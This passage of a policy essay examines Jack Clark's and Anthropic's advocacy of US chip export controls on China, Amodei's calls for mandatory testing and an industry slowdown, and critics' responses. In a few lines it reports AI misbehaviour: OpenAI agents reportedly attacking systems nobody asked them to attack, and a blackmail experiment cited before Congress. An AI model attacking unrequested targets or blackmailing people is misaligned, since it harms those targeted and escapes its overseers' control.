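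Anthropic kept campaigning throughout. A few days before the H200 decision, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025) that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He asked the senators to resist H200 sales and to tighten controls on the tools, which he considered more durable leverage because a country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips. He also said that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China, at some cost to its profits. By January 2026, Amodei was comparing chip sales to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (The Irish Times, 2026).

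In a 2026 paper on keeping America's lead, Anthropic called the export controls "incredibly successful" and said China was close because of talent, loopholes and distillation. In July 2026, Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese labs hadn't trained on the outputs of American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

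By those numbers, distillation had cut the US lead by about half. That complicates Clark's claim that the competition depends on compute. Chips still matter a great deal, but a lab that can query a better model needs fewer of them to stay close, and chip controls don't prevent those queries. Clark had noticed this problem when R1 came out. In July 2026, Congress was still preparing bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

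### Mandatory testing and a slowdown

In June 2026, a year after Clark told Khanna that it was too early for compulsory testing, his chief executive, Amodei, called for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Clark had wanted to agree on the tests before making them compulsory. Amodei called for compulsory testing because of new evidence of danger, above all what Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had revealed about cybersecurity.

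The essay also offered outsiders a reason to agree, which Clark's point about bargaining had lacked. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. But one standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, and it is hard to imagine the Chinese Communist Party accepting that.

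On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the whole industry must make models more capable at a slower pace. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

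In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) gives his reason as keeping America's technological edge. The curbs support his call for a slowdown, since American labs that slow down alone lose their lead unless something slows Chinese labs as well. Amodei thought the curbs would widen the lead significantly over three to five years, and he acknowledged that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to passages in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Beijing rejected the plan within days.

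Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but two months earlier Chhabra had estimated the US lead at six to nine months. The US couldn't slow down that long and stay ahead unless the controls first worked far better than they had so far, or China slowed down too. The plan does, however, give the delay a purpose, which Clark's 2025 testimony had left fairly vague.

These are Amodei's proposals, and Clark's own recent remarks have been about regulation. On 16 October 2026, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the superintelligence he works with. Folha de S.Paulo's *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026) reported that he compared AI companies without strict laws to a race car loose on the streets at night without brakes. He had also used a car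 analogy in 2025, but in that one the market supplied the seat belts.

He also said that President Trump opposed regulation and China did not, according to AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). This view of China is more favourable than the one he gave the House Select Committee, and closer to his 2023 briefing at the UN, where he cited China's rules on generative AI as an encouraging example. It doesn't strictly contradict his claim that the US can't manage AI risks in China, because a government can regulate its own companies without telling Americans anything.

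## How critics read the change, and how far the evidence bears them out

Nvidia, the White House and Beijing have accused Anthropic of exaggeration or fearmongering, while some people who worry about AI safety think Clark plays down the dangers. Most of these critics are attacking either Anthropic or general talk of an AI race, so their arguments apply to Clark only where he shares the position they criticize.

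### Commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to its models and needs enormous amounts of compute. If Chinese labs can't get good chips, the company faces weaker competitors and probably has fewer rival buyers for the chips.

Chinese academics made this case against Amodei and Anthropic after his September 2026 essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher who used to work with Amodei, said that a company's valuation rises once people believe its technology will decide national security. The newspaper also quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Associated Press reported that a spokesman for China's foreign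 ministry said fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The ministry did not mention the company's finances.

Nvidia attacked Anthropic in May 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Anthropic had written that smugglers were getting chips into China in prosthetic baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales" (PYMNTS, *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*). Nvidia loses sales when Washington tightens export controls, so its interest is at least as obvious as Anthropic's.

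The best-known attack was a reply to Clark himself. In October 2025 he shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, arguing that too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", answered that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting rules written that suit Anthropic and burden its smaller rivals. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

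That charge is about state AI laws, so it is little evidence of Clark's motives for wanting chip controls. On China, Sacks has nearly the opposite complaint. Fortune (2026) quoted him in August 2026 saying that a federal AI regulator, "a DMV for AI", would handicap the US because China wouldn't adopt the same constraints. Clark called the October 2025 attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Chips were not one of those areas, as Amodei had been criticising the administration's handling of the export restrictions, which Fortune (2025) noted that month.

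Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, described the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic as a convenient line for people who want faster development. That is fair, but Anthropic's argument is convenient too, and either side's argument can still be right.

Looking for positions that cost the company money is one way to tell conviction from self-interest. Anthropic stopped serving firms under Chinese ownership, and Amodei cited the lost revenue in his reply to Sacks, according to a summary by AllMind. AllMind also reports there that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so the company could probably afford the loss. Anthropic's share-sale filing listed future American limits on serving China-linked customers as a risk to its business (Zhou (2026) goes through these disclosures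 in *The China Clause*). This is some evidence of conviction, but it concerns who may use Claude, and the chip controls cost Anthropic very little.

The timing is slightly better evidence. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that allied countries develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. This was before R1 made DeepSeek a famous competitor, although as a chief executive he might have anticipated such competition.

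Anthropic's support for compulsory testing is also inconclusive evidence of its motives. A company that only wanted to hamper Chinese labs would have no reason to invite rules on itself, but, as Sacks argues, a large company can often bear such rules more easily than a small one. It would be stronger evidence of principle if Anthropic still supported the export controls when they seriously hurt its own sales or chip supply.

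Clark co-founded Anthropic and presumably has a financial stake in it, so he shares its conflict of interest. This matters most when outsiders can't check his claims, as with Anthropic's confidential tests of DeepSeek. His motives hardly matter to his argument about memory speed and the H20, because it relies on figures that anyone can dispute.

### Does talk of a race cause one?

Other critics think the race is partly an American invention. In May 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traced how technology companies had used fear of China to ask for military contracts, looser regulation and, in some cases, export controls. The article presents Amodei as a key promoter of these ideas but doesn't discuss Clark. It draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk.

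In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Clark was working on policy at OpenAI at the time, but the article doesn't connect him to the claim.

The main evidence that Americans misread China comes from Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing hasn't gathered the country's compute into one national effort, which a serious state attempt at AGI would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh states his conclusion in the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial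 general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

This is good evidence against the idea that the two governments are racing toward the same goal, an idea Clark accepted when he told Congress that Anthropic wanted to "win the race". It is weaker evidence against his case for export controls, because he also worried about misuse and accidents, which a Chinese company could cause while pursuing AGI for its own reasons. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

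The controls may also be part of the reason China hasn't sprinted. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. It would be hard to tell from outside whether China didn't want to race or wasn't able to.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that China doesn't appear to be racing but worry that American talk of a race will change this. They list three dangers in a race: the US might lose, the race might cause a war, and both countries might lose control of the AI. A government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent dominance has reason to skimp on safety or strike first. Rhodium Group similarly expects that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly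 in the Taiwan Strait.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, applied this criticism to Anthropic's founders in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He recalled Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Triolo thinks those risks had become much more pressing by 2025, when Amodei was campaigning for the US to win the race. He also names Clark, but mostly as an advocate of controls rather than as someone who had reversed himself.

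The opposing view is that controls give the US time and leverage to reach an agreement. Clark gave Congress a short version of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it more fully in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it for safety work and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would do nothing while the US pulled ahead, and then accept American terms. It also assumes that the American government would want a safety regime.

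The second assumption now looks like the bigger problem. After Amodei's essay, President Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. Leverage is little use to a government that doesn't want the deal. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip rules, so it hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race.

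There is some evidence that talk of a race makes cooperation harder. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, during a Shanghai AI conference in 2025. A Chinese participant there said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But it hasn't made cooperation impossible. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It's hard to tell whether the export controls helped bring about that agreement or delayed it.

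### What safety writers made of the hearing

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised Clark personally in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, his review of the June 2025 hearing. He wrote that Clark said many very helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink". He did not object to the chip controls and called selling chips to China foolish. He also agreed with Clark that safety and speed did not yet conflict much, though he expected far more real trade-offs later.

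Mowshowitz objected to what Clark wouldn't say. When Representative Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks, Mowshowitz thought Clark should simply have said "yes", because Congress could start building a testing regime before anyone had settled the details. When members asked about jobs, Clark talked about training and gathering data, although Amodei had publicly predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Representative Hinson asked whether Anthropic staff who came from the Biden administration and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, had conflicts of interest. Clark answered by talking about winning the race. Mowshowitz recognized that Clark was in a difficult political position but found the answer deeply disappointing.

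This reflects a disagreement about the value of winning. Mowshowitz preferred the account of another witness, Mark Beall, who described two races, one for ordinary economic and military advantage and the other to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks everyone loses the second race by default, even if America gets there first. Clark told the committee that winning wasn't sufficient, but he still presented it as desirable.

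Mowshowitz also accused Anthropic of hiding that the situation was worse than the public realised. It seems fairer to say that Anthropic understated the situation. Mowshowitz gave no example of a hidden fact, and Amodei's forecast about jobs was already public. Clark had brought up the blackmail experiment himself, and when Representative Moran asked about AI doing its own research, Clark said that nobody would want a system capable of blackmail to design its successor.

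Other safety writers were happier, mostly with the members of Congress. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Clark may deserve some credit, since he gave lawmakers a date for powerful AI and a vivid example of AI misbehaviour.

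Later events mostly support Mowshowitz on testing. Amodei called for compulsory tests within a year of Clark's "too early" remark, and Congress could have spent that year preparing them. But Clark's caution also made political sense. Four months after the hearing, he wrote bluntly about AI threatening humanity, and the White House's AI adviser accused his company of fearmongering.

### Do the controls work?

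CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes an old disagreement. Hawks want to keep American technology at home, while their opponents want to sell it everywhere and make it the world's standard, arguing that strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology. Sacks belongs to the second group on chips, and his objection applies to export controls regardless of who supports them. He has argued that it's better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

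Critics say that the controls let too many chips through and that they push China to build its own. Chips that get through limit how much the controls hold China back, but they also give it less reason to build replacements. China has a strong reason to invest in replacements when the controls hold and it feels the shortage. Both criticisms can be right only if the controls are tight enough to alarm Beijing but too loose to stop its labs.

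There is good reason to think many chips got past the controls. In 2025 Anthropic cited documented smuggling cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*. That total is a minimum, because it leaves out smuggling that nobody caught. The estimate Feith gave the Senate is meant to include undetected smuggling, but it is very uncertain, with a high end more than five times its low end. Even the low end, equal to 290,000 H100s, makes Nvidia's talk of "tall tales" look badly misleading. It is also awkward for Anthropic, which called the same controls "incredibly successful".

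The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is also uncertain. Clark's estimate of six months came from Anthropic's own tests, and Chhabra's estimate of six to nine months, in July 2026, was the judgment of an executive whose company wanted tighter controls. Chhabra blamed distillation, but China's Ministry of Commerce called American accusations of industrial-scale distillation groundless, according to Global Times. The newspaper also quoted Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as saying China could catch up as early as 2026. His company benefits from open models, and many of the best are Chinese.

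A lead of six to nine months could exist whether the policy achieved nothing or stopped China from drawing level. Clark said at a forum in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had arbitrarily large amounts of compute. That is plausible, given how good its researchers are, but the prediction is untested because DeepSeek hasn't had that much compute.

The claim that controls sped up China's chip industry has the same problem. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the American restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Triolo cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain, but testing the claim requires knowing how many good chips China makes and how many it would have made without the controls. In 2017, five years before the main controls, China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, so it would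 surely have wanted its own chips anyway.

Feith's numbers allow a rough upper limit on Chinese chip output. If smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, Chinese chips supplied at most the other two thirds, and probably much less, since that remainder also includes American chips that China bought legally. The limit rests on a shaky smuggling estimate and measures installed compute rather than annual production, but it suggests that China's own industry hadn't yet made foreign chips unnecessary.

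Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. They're probably right, and Clark wrote something similar about R1. But controls could still be worthwhile if they delayed the most capable systems by a year and someone used that year well. Triolo lists harms from the controls, including hundreds of billions of dollars in costs to chip companies and their suppliers, Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and lost cooperation on safety. A delay of a few months might not justify those harms.

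### Clark's forecasts in December 2026

Clark told Congress that powerful AI could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, could work in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics and software, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a reasonable description of them. But people still direct most research at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that only a few people thought AGI had already arrived.

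The forecast has done well so far, though it hasn't fully come true and the period it covers hasn't ended. For comparison, a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Clark's wording did protect him a little, since "could be buildable" is hard to prove wrong.

His forecast about the gap has been less accurate. He wrote in September 2025 that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, implying that the US would regain most of its lead. Chhabra estimated that the lead had grown by three months at most.

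Clark's forecast about chip sales is harder to judge. He wrote that the H20 would let Chinese developers train and deploy the best models in weeks rather than years. A year after the administration allowed H20 sales, Anthropic still thought China was at least six months behind. That is weak evidence against his forecast unless the chips arrived in large numbers. The H200 can't be used to test it, since none had reached China by April 2026. In any case, it would be hard to separate the effect of legal sales from that of smuggling and rented compute.

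### Same aims, different facts

Clark's defenders can say that he always wanted the US to lead and changed his methods only because the facts about compute, timelines and Chinese labs had changed.

Triolo's article is hostile to the controls but contains some support for this. He traces the idea of governing AI through compute partly to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Clark co-wrote. According to Triolo, the report identified compute as a key factor. Clark was therefore interested in compute before Anthropic had Chinese competitors.

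But new facts about chips and timelines don't explain everything he told Congress. They don't show that an authoritarian country's AI must be authoritarian, and they don't require anyone to talk about winning. The shorter timelines that make controls look urgent also make a race more dangerous, because they leave less time for safety work and negotiation. Amodei described that danger in 2017. Clark's position also depends on believing that falling behind China is the greater risk. He clearly believed this by June 2025, but he didn't explain to the committee how he had weighed the two risks.
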